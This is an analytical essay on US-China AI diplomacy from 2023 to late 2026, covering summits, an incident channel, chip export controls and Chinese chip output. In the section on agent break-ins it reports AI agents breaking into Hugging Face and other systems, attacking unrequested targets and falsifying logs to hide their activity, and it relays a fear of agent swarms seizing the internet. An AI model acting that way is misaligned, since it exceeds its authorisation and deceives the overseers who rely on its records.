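| September 2026, New York and Washington | Small in July, growing since | Incident warnings, and laboratories that "police themselves" | An incident channel and further talks | 2 (incident warnings) |
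| November 2026, Shenzhen | Six to nine months | Shared testing practice, and humans involved in military decisions | Human involvement, according to Bessent | 3, if Beijing confirms it |

For 2023 and 2024, the second column gives only a general impression. Epoch AI later estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed by 4 to 14 months since 2023, but this doesn't show what either government believed at the time.

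### Agreements made while China was behind

China attended Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It joined the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union in signing a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to study the risks together but accepted no limits on their own work. Two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI.

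Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and seem to have gone badly. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Singer is an American scholar, and Chinese diplomats might say that they were raising the subject that mattered most to them. His account fits Chris McGuire's suspicion that Beijing uses safety talks to seek technology. It also fits a simpler explanation, that Chinese officials did not yet take extreme risks as seriously as the Americans did, though Singer thinks this has since changed.

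Washington refused in 2024 to trade chips for safety commitments, and Singer thinks it should refuse again. He doesn't say what commitments Beijing might have given, so Beijing may have been refusing to make safety concessions at Geneva or trying to get good terms for them.

Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. It is the clearest commitment on AI that Beijing has made to Washington, and it came only four months after Beijing suspended the nuclear arms control consultations.

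The timing of the Lima commitment counts against the view that near-parity allowed Beijing to commit itself without losing face. Beijing made the commitment when its models were behind, two months before much of the world concluded from R1 that China was catching up.

A defender of the parity view can reply that Beijing had little face to lose, since it was accepting a limit that the United States, Britain and France had already accepted in 2022. The pledge also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI could still help detect an attack or recommend a target. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter published after the Beijing summit, reports that Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead. Nobody has found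 a way to check whether either side is keeping the pledge.

But if the Lima agreement required too little of Beijing to be evidence against the parity view, the 2026 talks and incident channel can't be used to support that view, because they also required too little.

### Two years without talks

The two governments held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years after Geneva. During that time, in February 2025, R1 briefly tied with the best American model. On the parity view, this should have been a good time for Beijing to negotiate.

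The trade conflict made negotiation difficult in 2025. Donald Trump returned to office in January and imposed new tariffs, and the two countries retaliated until duties reached 145 percent. Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in October. The Trump administration also disliked AI regulation on principle, so Beijing's willingness to make safety concessions might have made no difference, and it is unclear which government was holding back.

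The first public signs of renewed interest from China came before both the Beijing summit and Mythos. In January 2026, Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called at Davos for the two governments to revive their official dialogue. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Neither was speaking for the government, but people with such connections rarely campaign abroad for something their government opposes.

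### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Trump went to Beijing on May 13, a few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos and withheld it from public release to keep it from hackers. Singer writes that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades. Bessent had warned that criminals could use AI to launch large-scale attacks on American banks.

Bessent described the coming AI talks as one of the three most important achievements of the summit. He told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue the following Tuesday, but in much broader terms and without giving an agenda. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the countries should work together "to promote the development and governance of AI", according to The Standard.

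In an essay published as Trump arrived, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential state think tank, cited Mythos as evidence that AI was advancing quickly and that managing its risks had become a global problem. The think tank warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States had the resources to lead a response.

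Supporters of the pressure view can point out that Beijing agreed to talk soon after Mythos showed an American company's frightening lead in cyber operations. But Mythos also gave Beijing a reason to talk that was unrelated to being behind. Singer expected Chinese models to reach similar capabilities soon and pose similar risks, and a government may want help keeping dangerous tools from criminals whether domestic or foreign companies are about to make them.

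If Beijing had been acting out of fear of American power, it would likely have asked for limits on American models. The public accounts of the Beijing summit mention no such request. They describe a dialogue in which the United States mainly wanted to restrict third parties, a goal two rivals can easily share.

Keeping powerful models from non-state actors becomes harder once Chinese open-weight models are good enough to worry about, because criminals can download them too. Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights in July, but its results in official cyber tests were too weak for the release to count as the kind of proliferation Bessent feared. Even so, an effective agreement would eventually require China to restrict open-weight releases, which are central to its global AI strategy, and Beijing has not made that concession.

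Washington hasn't done much about this either. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open-weight models, that American technology companies resisted, and that the administration exempted the models from its own testing arrangements.

### The agent break-ins and the incident channel

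Bessent predicted that talks would start within four to eight weeks of the Beijing summit, but they began four months after it. In the meantime, both governments had gained a more concrete topic to discuss, AI agents.

In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during what was meant to be a safety exercise. VOA reported that the agents falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems.

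These incidents showed how an accident could turn into an international crisis. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying that if American AI agents entered sensitive Chinese systems, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that the attack was not deliberate. Beijing would face the same problem if Chinese agents entered American systems. Bessent's description of the agenda broadened accordingly. In May he had talked mostly about non-state actors, but Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that by late September he was also talking about protocols for uncontrollable autonomous agents.

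The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests that Chinese leaders trust their own AI companies to stay under control and worry more about an American laboratory rushing out a dangerous model. There is no direct evidence for this, but it's plausible. The best-known break-ins all involved American models, so Beijing could expect to learn more from an incident channel than it would have to reveal. This makes the channel a small concession for China, at least until Chinese AI agents can cause similar trouble.

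The first official discussion was held in New York on September 20, during a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American one. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is a short report, mostly about trade, with one sentence on AI. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

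At the Washington summit that ended on September 25, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel and to hold another exchange in November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The two governments described the AI agreement similarly but used different names for the talks. The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and called the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Chinese foreign ministry called them the China-US AI Dialogue.

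Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the ministry said China respected the American wording and went on using its own. The matter is trivial, but it shows how Beijing can accept the substance of an American proposal without appearing to adopt American language. It also suggests that Beijing can fairly easily manage the loss of face involved in a minor agreement.

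The White House set no date for the channel to start operating and did not say which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction matters because reporting an accident means admitting that one of the country's companies lost control of a system, whereas a government accused of an attack has to prove that it didn't order it. A telephone line would help in both cases only if the person answering knew what the company had been doing.

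### What the two sides agreed in Shenzhen

On November 10 Bessent raised expectations for the next summit, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would have moved the talks to the fourth level of concession.

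Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. In his public remarks at APEC, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation". He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and people had to be careful with it.

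The next day, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not say what these would be or when officials would negotiate them. The two statements are compatible if Trump objects to global rules but will consider a deal with Xi. They mark a change from September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A series of technology outages had meanwhile put him under pressure at home and led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

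Bessent gave the most specific account. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. If Beijing confirms the agreement, it would extend the Lima commitment from nuclear weapons to the rest of the armed forces.

Such an extension would matter to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that the PLA has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Requiring a human to take part in every decision would remove some of that advantage for both the Chinese and American armed forces.

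But in the same interview Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly, saying neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. This second version would allow a general to order an offensive and then let machines pick every target, which the first would not. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found neither version in any written statement released after the talks. Xi's call for human control of AI is consistent with what Bessent said, but Xi has used much the same words since July without mentioning military decisions. Until Beijing publishes something about the agreement, it is weaker evidence than the one reached in Lima.

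It is also unclear what happened to the exchange on testing. Reuters, NPR and VOA covered the Shenzhen summit without mentioning a separate session of the AI dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have been the exchange planned for November. The two sides had already described the timetable differently. China's commerce ministry counted the September discussion in New York as the first dialogue, while Yeni Şafak, citing the American government, called the November talks "inaugural".

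Relations have since become more difficult. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. On November 25 China's foreign ministry responded to reports that Washington was planning new tariffs, according to Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026). On December 1 China's commerce ministry complained about the new chip rules and American sanctions on Chinese AI startups accused of stealing trade secrets, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. None of these reports mentions Beijing threatening to leave the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and the trade truce runs until January 10.

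### What can and cannot be separated

Four developments might explain why Beijing became more active in 2026: better Chinese models, the trade truce, Mythos, and the agent break-ins. The Lima agreement came before all of them. The Beijing summit came after the first three, and the Washington and Shenzhen summits came after all four.

The order of events rules out some explanations. The break-ins can't have caused the May agreement to start a dialogue, because they happened later, though they probably shaped the incident channel. Beijing did not need near-parity in AI to agree to a declaration on the use of nuclear weapons. The release of R1 was not enough on its own to restart the talks, which resumed more than a year later.

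The order of events doesn't show whether Chinese progress, the truce or Mythos mattered most in bringing about the May agreement, because all three were in place when Trump arrived in Beijing. If the truce expires in January and China continues the dialogue, that would suggest that the dialogue didn't depend on the trade relationship. A suspension would be harder to interpret, because Beijing has broken off arms control talks before to protest against something unrelated.

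Beijing's motives are also harder to judge because Treasury and trade officials have been discussing AI in the same meetings as tariffs. A promise about AI could be a concession on safety or a small concession made to get a better trade deal. The two governments have proposed lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods on each side, and Beijing would have reason to accept an incident hotline in return even if nobody there cared about AI safety. This is speculation about motives, but nothing in the public record rules it out.

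Chinese progress may also have made Beijing more able to take part in serious safety talks, whatever its effect on Beijing's desire to win. None of the three views describes this. In Geneva, American technical experts had no counterparts to talk to. By 2026 China had people working on the same problems and getting similar answers, partly because Chinese laboratories now had models worth testing. Singer notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to his company's.

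It would matter most at the fourth level, where the two sides compare testing methods. Singer wants them to start with how to organise "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He would keep some things secret, including techniques for getting sensitive data out of a model and specialised biological knowledge. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, also favours exchanges on testing and red-teaming but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington had defined alone. She and Singer still seem to agree on much of what the rules might cover.

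The overtaking view doesn't fit the September agreement well. On that view, Beijing should have been most stubborn in the weeks after Kimi K3 came out in July, yet it agreed to the incident channel two months later. Beijing's conduct changed less than its position in the rankings did. By November the gap had widened, but Xi was still making the same general appeal he had made in Shanghai soon after K3's release.

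That could support the pressure view, which predicts little change as long as China is only months behind. More likely, the concessions were too small for the gap to affect them. McGuire said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, but acknowledged that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

Every agreement also needed Washington's consent, so its date shows only when both sides were willing. Beijing may have been willing earlier, and Washington's position may be the one that changed. Chan thinks Trump has room to approve AI talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. If so, the American lead made the 2026 agreements easier to reach by reassuring Washington. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's argument suggested the opposite, that a shrinking lead would give the United States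 more reason to cooperate.

### The limit that Washington has not proposed

No public account of the official talks mentions an American proposal for verified limits on AI development. In Geneva the Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks, and in Lima they asked for a declaration. In 2026 they proposed keeping models from non-state actors, warning each other of incidents and sharing testing practices. Before the September talks, Reuters reported that Washington had raised the idea of asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves", which would require no inspectors and set no limit on development, and to share information about AI-linked cyberattacks.

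The Center for American Progress urged the administration that month to ask China "outright" whether it was open to mechanisms for pacing, which it probably would not have done if Washington had already asked. American officials may have raised the subject in private, but they have not said so, and their public statements suggest they did not.

On September 8 Bessent dismissed the idea of a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." As far as the record shows, this is a prediction about China, though he stated it as fact. He may well be right, given Beijing's distrust of arms control and its record of protecting frontier development at home. The claim also suits an administration that doesn't want to pause. *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported in June that Bessent saw losing the race as the greatest danger. In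 November he said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A pause by both sides would in principle preserve that lead, but he has shown no interest in finding out if Beijing would accept one.

Beijing's resistance at the fifth level is therefore untested. The strongest predictions of all three views are about verified limits, which neither government has proposed.

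The closest China has come to making an offer is a post by the state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), around the beginning of September. The post mentioned joint testing and "possible regulation" of AI capabilities that could cause serious harm. As written, that goes further than anything Washington has proposed. Many observers took the post as a signal of Beijing's conditions for the talks, but it does not commit the Chinese government to anything, and it also included a long attack on Anthropic.

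The post set two conditions. Washington had to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition and show that any rules would also bind American companies. On the second condition, CCTV asked why China should restrict its models before the United States had investigated its own companies and opened them to outside audits. The Center for American Progress argues that Washington has already met most of this condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The Center also points out that the federal government has at times restricted the release of American models without restricting Chinese open-weight ones. Beijing could still answer that the federal rules are secret and that one state's audits are not a national commitment.

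Xi's appeals for coordination are harder to test than these conditions, because Beijing risks little by calling for cooperation that Washington has already refused. Fu Cong's conditional offer to join nuclear talks in 2020 carried little risk for the same reason. At Shenzhen, Xi looked more willing than Trump to accept limits, and *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Benton, 2026) contrasted the two on that basis.

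Beijing's preference for the United Nations carries a similarly low risk. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo said that China wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, with the bilateral dialogue as a complement. Because Trump opposes global regulation, China can support a UN process without much danger of having to obey strict rules. Xi may still sincerely believe that a dangerous AI system could threaten the party's rule, while also seeing the advantage of letting Trump be the one to refuse.

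An offer that would restrict Chinese companies or open them to outside scrutiny would be more informative. Beijing could say how capable a model would have to be before its maker delayed the release, invite American specialists to watch a test of a new Chinese model, or promise to withhold the weights of models that passed an agreed danger threshold. Washington could find out fairly quickly whether Beijing meant any of these offers.

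CCTV's first condition, that Washington separate technological competition from security, could be much less promising. China's commerce ministry describes American limits on chips and computing power as an attempt to suppress Chinese AI. If Beijing counts those limits as technological competition, the condition is another way of raising them, as its diplomats did in Geneva.

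## Whether home-made chips change what Beijing wants from a deal

At the Geneva talks in 2024, Chinese diplomats pressed for relief from export controls. At the time, China made few of its own accelerators, the chips built to train and run AI models. It makes more now, and Chinese companies run some of their best models on them. That could change what Beijing would want in return for a safety concession.

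A government that needs its rival's chips has a reason to offer concessions for them. Stafford and Trager model this kind of bargain, in which one side accepts restraint in exchange for technology. If China could make enough good accelerators, it would gain less from the bargain and have less to fear from refusing it. But it would also find an agreement easier to defend at home, because nobody could say it had given in to get chips.

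In the earlier example with invented numbers, a Beijing that expected to overtake valued refusing a limit at 50 and accepting it at 25. If Washington added chips worth 30 to the offer, accepting would be worth 55, and Beijing would agree. But if Chinese chips could do half the same work, the American ones would be worth only 15. Even if the loss of face also fell by 5, accepting would be worth 45, and Beijing would refuse again. This calculation assumes that the chips wouldn't help China race. If Beijing could take delivery and then break the agreement, the chips would make racing more attractive too.

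### What China can make

Huawei makes the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend line. Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu also design AI chips, but most estimates of Chinese output count only Huawei's.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. The newest model, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output for 2026 comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by linking hundreds of them into one system, and Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei competes best.

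Many of these chips are only partly Chinese. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled such parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. If Huawei had to rely only on Chinese-made memory of this kind, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

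In September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that the company had no plans for a full international launch of its AI chips because it couldn't satisfy demand in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei has also raised the price of one version of the 950 by 60 percent, Inc. Russia reports. But it now promises its next chip, the 960, for the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, with twice the training performance of the 950. That would put the 960 about level with Nvidia's H100, which was released five years earlier.

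Chinese companies mostly use these chips for inference, which means running a finished model. DeepSeek runs V4 on Ascend chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to optimise for the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT, the version suited to training, in Inner Mongolia. That is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. But Inc. Russia reports that leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still train their models on Nvidia chips. Huawei expects many developers to start training on the 950DT only in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*.

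### Where the 2 percent comes from

In his May 2026 essay, McGuire wrote that China would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms that year. He gave no source, but the figure probably comes from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a forecast he had published the previous December. The forecast multiplies the number of chips each company would make by the performance of each chip. On its most generous assumptions, Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and reach 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power. The middle case assumes one million Huawei chips, which gives 2 percent.

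If so, the figure compares Huawei with Nvidia, and "China" and "American firms" are loose terms for them. Counting other Chinese chipmakers would raise the percentage, and counting other American chips, such as Google's, would lower it. Several other estimates are close to McGuire's. David Feith, a former official in the first Trump administration, cited one in Senate testimony (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*). Jon Finer, deputy national security adviser under Biden, gave another, reported in MeriTalk's *Witnesses warn Congress against AI chip sales to China*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has also estimated how far ahead the United States would be without chip exports or smuggling.

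| Source | What it compares | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, December 2025, middle case | Huawei with Nvidia, 2026 | about 2 percent |
| McGuire, December 2025, high case | Huawei with Nvidia, 2026 | 4 percent |
| Feith, citing IFP | Huawei with the United States, 2026 | 1 to 2 percent |
| Finer, in MeriTalk | China with the West | 1 to 3 percent |
| IFP | China with the United States, chips made in 2026 | 2 to 5 percent |
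| Epoch AI | Huawei with Nvidia, 2026 | just under 4 percent, 6 at most |

Nearly all these people and organisations favour export controls or wrote for readers who do, and they draw on some of the same company roadmaps, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, even by Epoch AI's highest figure, China falls far short of supplying itself with chips.

The 2 percent measures only what China makes in a year, and Chinese companies can use much more. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres abroad. Before November 2026, IFP expected such rentals to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response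 before Trump summit* (2026). Access to foreign chips helps explain how China can make so few of its own and be only six to nine months behind in models.

### Beijing's answers to offers and restrictions

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China. It allowed them again in July, but Beijing then refused to let the chips in. McGuire called the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", since Chinese companies were so short of chips that any American ones would have helped. The only other explanation he considered was that Beijing didn't know how severe the shortage was.

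If it was a tactic, it worked. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, without Beijing making any safety commitment. McGuire attributes the approval partly to a fear in Washington that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, which would make the controls pointless. Beijing may have helped create that fear by behaving as if Huawei's chips were good enough.

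Beijing then held back again, reportedly urging some companies to pause H200 purchases and use Chinese chips instead, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. By April 2026 no H200s had reached China. American licensing rules were partly responsible, but Feith also suspected Chinese resistance. He suggested that some in Beijing wanted to make companies rely on Huawei, while others were holding out for Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips or could already get better chips by smuggling and renting.

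The refusal may not have lasted. In November a U.S. House committee said Washington had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline listed by CFR. The approved chips may not all have been delivered, so this is better evidence of American policy than of what Beijing let in.

Beijing responded very differently when Washington tightened chip controls. On November 16 the Commerce Department announced that suppliers would need a licence to sell chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at about 330 advanced Nvidia chips. Existing data centres got 90 days to obtain approval, and some shopping and social media systems are exempt, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US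 Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil.

China's commerce ministry answered the next day with "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition". It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked to settle the matter through consultation (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. Chinese experts told the state newspaper Global Times that the rule would not stop China's steady progress in AI (*Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*).

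Investors thought the rule would hurt some Chinese companies and help others. Shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6 percent, while those of SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's processors, rose by as much as 9 percent. American controls guarantee that SMIC and Huawei have customers who might otherwise buy from Nvidia. As the Chinese chip industry grows, more people in China have reason to be content with the controls. They would gain nothing from a deal that traded safety commitments for American chips.

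### Does Beijing still ask for chips when safety comes up?

It doesn't appear to have done so at Shenzhen, at least in public. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, yet according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, China's official account of the meeting didn't mention AI chips. The Chinese embassy in Washington issued a statement that day on preventing AI risks and keeping AI under human control. As quoted in The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*, the statement didn't mention chips either.

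This looks like a change from Geneva, but the setting has changed too. China Daily reported that the first AI discussion of 2026 took place inside the trade consultations. Beijing already used those consultations to complain about chips, and in May 2025 its commerce ministry said it had protested there against American guidance warning companies about Ascend chips (Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025)). Chinese officials no longer have to raise chips in a safety meeting, because they can do so in the next session of the trade talks.

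Xi also had a reason to keep quiet. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times (*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*) that Beijing blamed the new curbs on divisions within the administration and saw Trump as its best hope of preventing more. On this view, Beijing wanted relief at Shenzhen as much as before and thought friendliness was a better way to get it.

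Beijing can also offer critical minerals instead of safety concessions. According to The Business Times, the truce has rested on a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions as long as China kept supplying those minerals. In 2025 the administration shelved a rule that would have extended restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, after Beijing threatened retaliation. Beijing has reason to prefer offering minerals over safety commitments, because it can stop shipments at any time and doesn't have to let inspectors into Chinese laboratories. As long as Washington accepts minerals in exchange, Beijing has little need to offer limits on AI.

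### Confidence or a pose

Beijing does not seem confident in Chinese chips, or it would have minded less about losing rented ones. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Bloomberg that export controls upset Chinese leaders more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. Large-scale chip smuggling suggests that companies can't buy good enough chips at home, and Huawei's 60 percent price increase suggests that it has none to spare. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief scientist, said in January that "the main bottleneck is production capacity", according to testimony published by FDD (2026), an American think tank.

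But if Beijing were only bluffing to get better chips, it should have taken the H200s as soon as they were available. It could have been holding out for Blackwells, though that would have meant risking a large loss of computing power. McGuire estimated that three million H200s would have given China more computing power in 2026 than it could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. Trump said in November that he might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced chips.

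I think the record fits a government that is confident about the future and knows it is short of chips now.

Huawei needs customers to fund its next chips and developers to use its software, which Epoch AI considers far less mature than Nvidia's. Turning away American chips secures both, but worsens China's chip shortage for a few years. Rented and smuggled chips made that shortage bearable, so Beijing could refuse the H200 and still object strongly to losing the rentals. IFP likewise expects Beijing to keep requiring purchases of Chinese chips whatever Washington decides to sell.

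One problem with this explanation is that Huawei already sells everything it makes. IFP points out that American chips would therefore add to China's computing power without reducing sales of Chinese ones, so Beijing may be giving up a lot of computing power to protect Huawei from competition that wouldn't yet hurt it.

Beijing has hesitated to take American chips even when Washington asked for no safety commitments in return, so it is unlikely to accept limits on its models to get them. It may respond more to the threat of losing access it already has. That gives some support to the pressure view, although Beijing first responded to the November rule by threatening countermeasures, and it offered no concession on safety.

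### The dispute over trading chips for safety

Few American experts want such a trade. Singer rejects it outright. Sheehan doubts that half-hearted safety work can succeed, and argues that Washington should walk away if Chinese officials want to discuss only chips. He would still share safety techniques with China, even ones that make its models slightly more capable, such as a method that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

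Sheehan's doubt is persuasive for shared testing, where a reluctant partner could make only a token effort and learn nothing. It is less persuasive for verified limits, because a country can keep to a ceiling on the size of its training runs without caring about safety, provided that inspectors can check. The 1972 accords were also a trade, and neither side had to believe in the other's reasons.

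McGuire objects to giving China the chips at all, and points out that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other build nuclear weapons. He would keep export controls out of the safety dialogue and close the loopholes that allow chip renting and smuggling.

In Gan's model, a joint pause usually fails if the follower has as much computing power as the leader. This adds to McGuire's case, because selling China large numbers of chips in return for a pause could make the pause impossible to keep. Renting chips to China would be safer than selling them, since Washington can cut off a rental but can't take back a chip. The November rule already requires overseas data centres to seek licences, and Washington could in principle make those licences depend on how the Chinese customer tests its models. Nobody seems to have proposed this publicly, and Beijing might well call it another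 form of coercion.

Critics of McGuire often argue that controls push China to build its own chips and so destroy American leverage in the long run. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable controls, so it would have pursued its own chips anyway. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. If that is right, American leverage will last through the years in which an agreement on frontier models would matter most. The forecast depends on China remaining short of advanced memory and chipmaking machines. That shortage depends on Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States.

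Chinese officials make a different objection, that the controls destroy the trust talks depend on. The foreign ministry said the November rule broke understandings between the two sides. Washington also announced it just before the summit, the kind of timing Xiao had warned against. Beijing can ask why Washington would keep its word on limiting American models if it breaks its word on chips.

The talks went ahead anyway, so the controls have not prevented dialogue. They may do more to hinder an actual deal, because Beijing can't count on Washington to keep its side. Within twenty months Washington blocked the H20, allowed it, approved a much better chip and then restricted rentals. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, attributed the November rule to the controversy that had just led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign. If the controls can tighten because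 of American scandals, China may not be able to get them loosened through good behaviour. Congress is also considering a bill that would write chip limits into law, which would leave a president with less to offer.

Export controls could also obstruct verification, whatever Chinese officials think of American motives. To check a limit on AI development, inspectors would probably have to count the chips in Chinese data centres. They would find smuggled chips, perhaps hundreds of thousands, and Washington could use the results to trace and prosecute the suppliers. Beijing would therefore have good reason to refuse the count even if it would accept the limit. An amnesty for chips already in China might remove that obstacle, and would be a smaller concession for Washington than selling new ones.

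## What Chinese officials, state media and experts say about the gap and about slowing down

Chinese officials rarely discuss in public whether progress in AI should change what China concedes. The most revealing episode came in September 2026, two months before Washington restricted chip rentals, when the head of an American AI company published an essay proposing both to slow frontier development and to tighten controls on China. State newspapers and Chinese scholars responded within days. Many took the proposal as a sign that China was catching up, and almost none discussed whether China should slow down too.

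### A slowdown with chip controls attached

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow how quickly they made AI models more capable. One reason was that AI had begun to help build its successors, which had sped up progress since about the summer. The other was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

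Under pacing, as he described it, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

The plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that this was possible and compliance could be verified. Only the third step involves China. An agreement at that step would amount to a verified limit on development, the most demanding of the five levels of concession.

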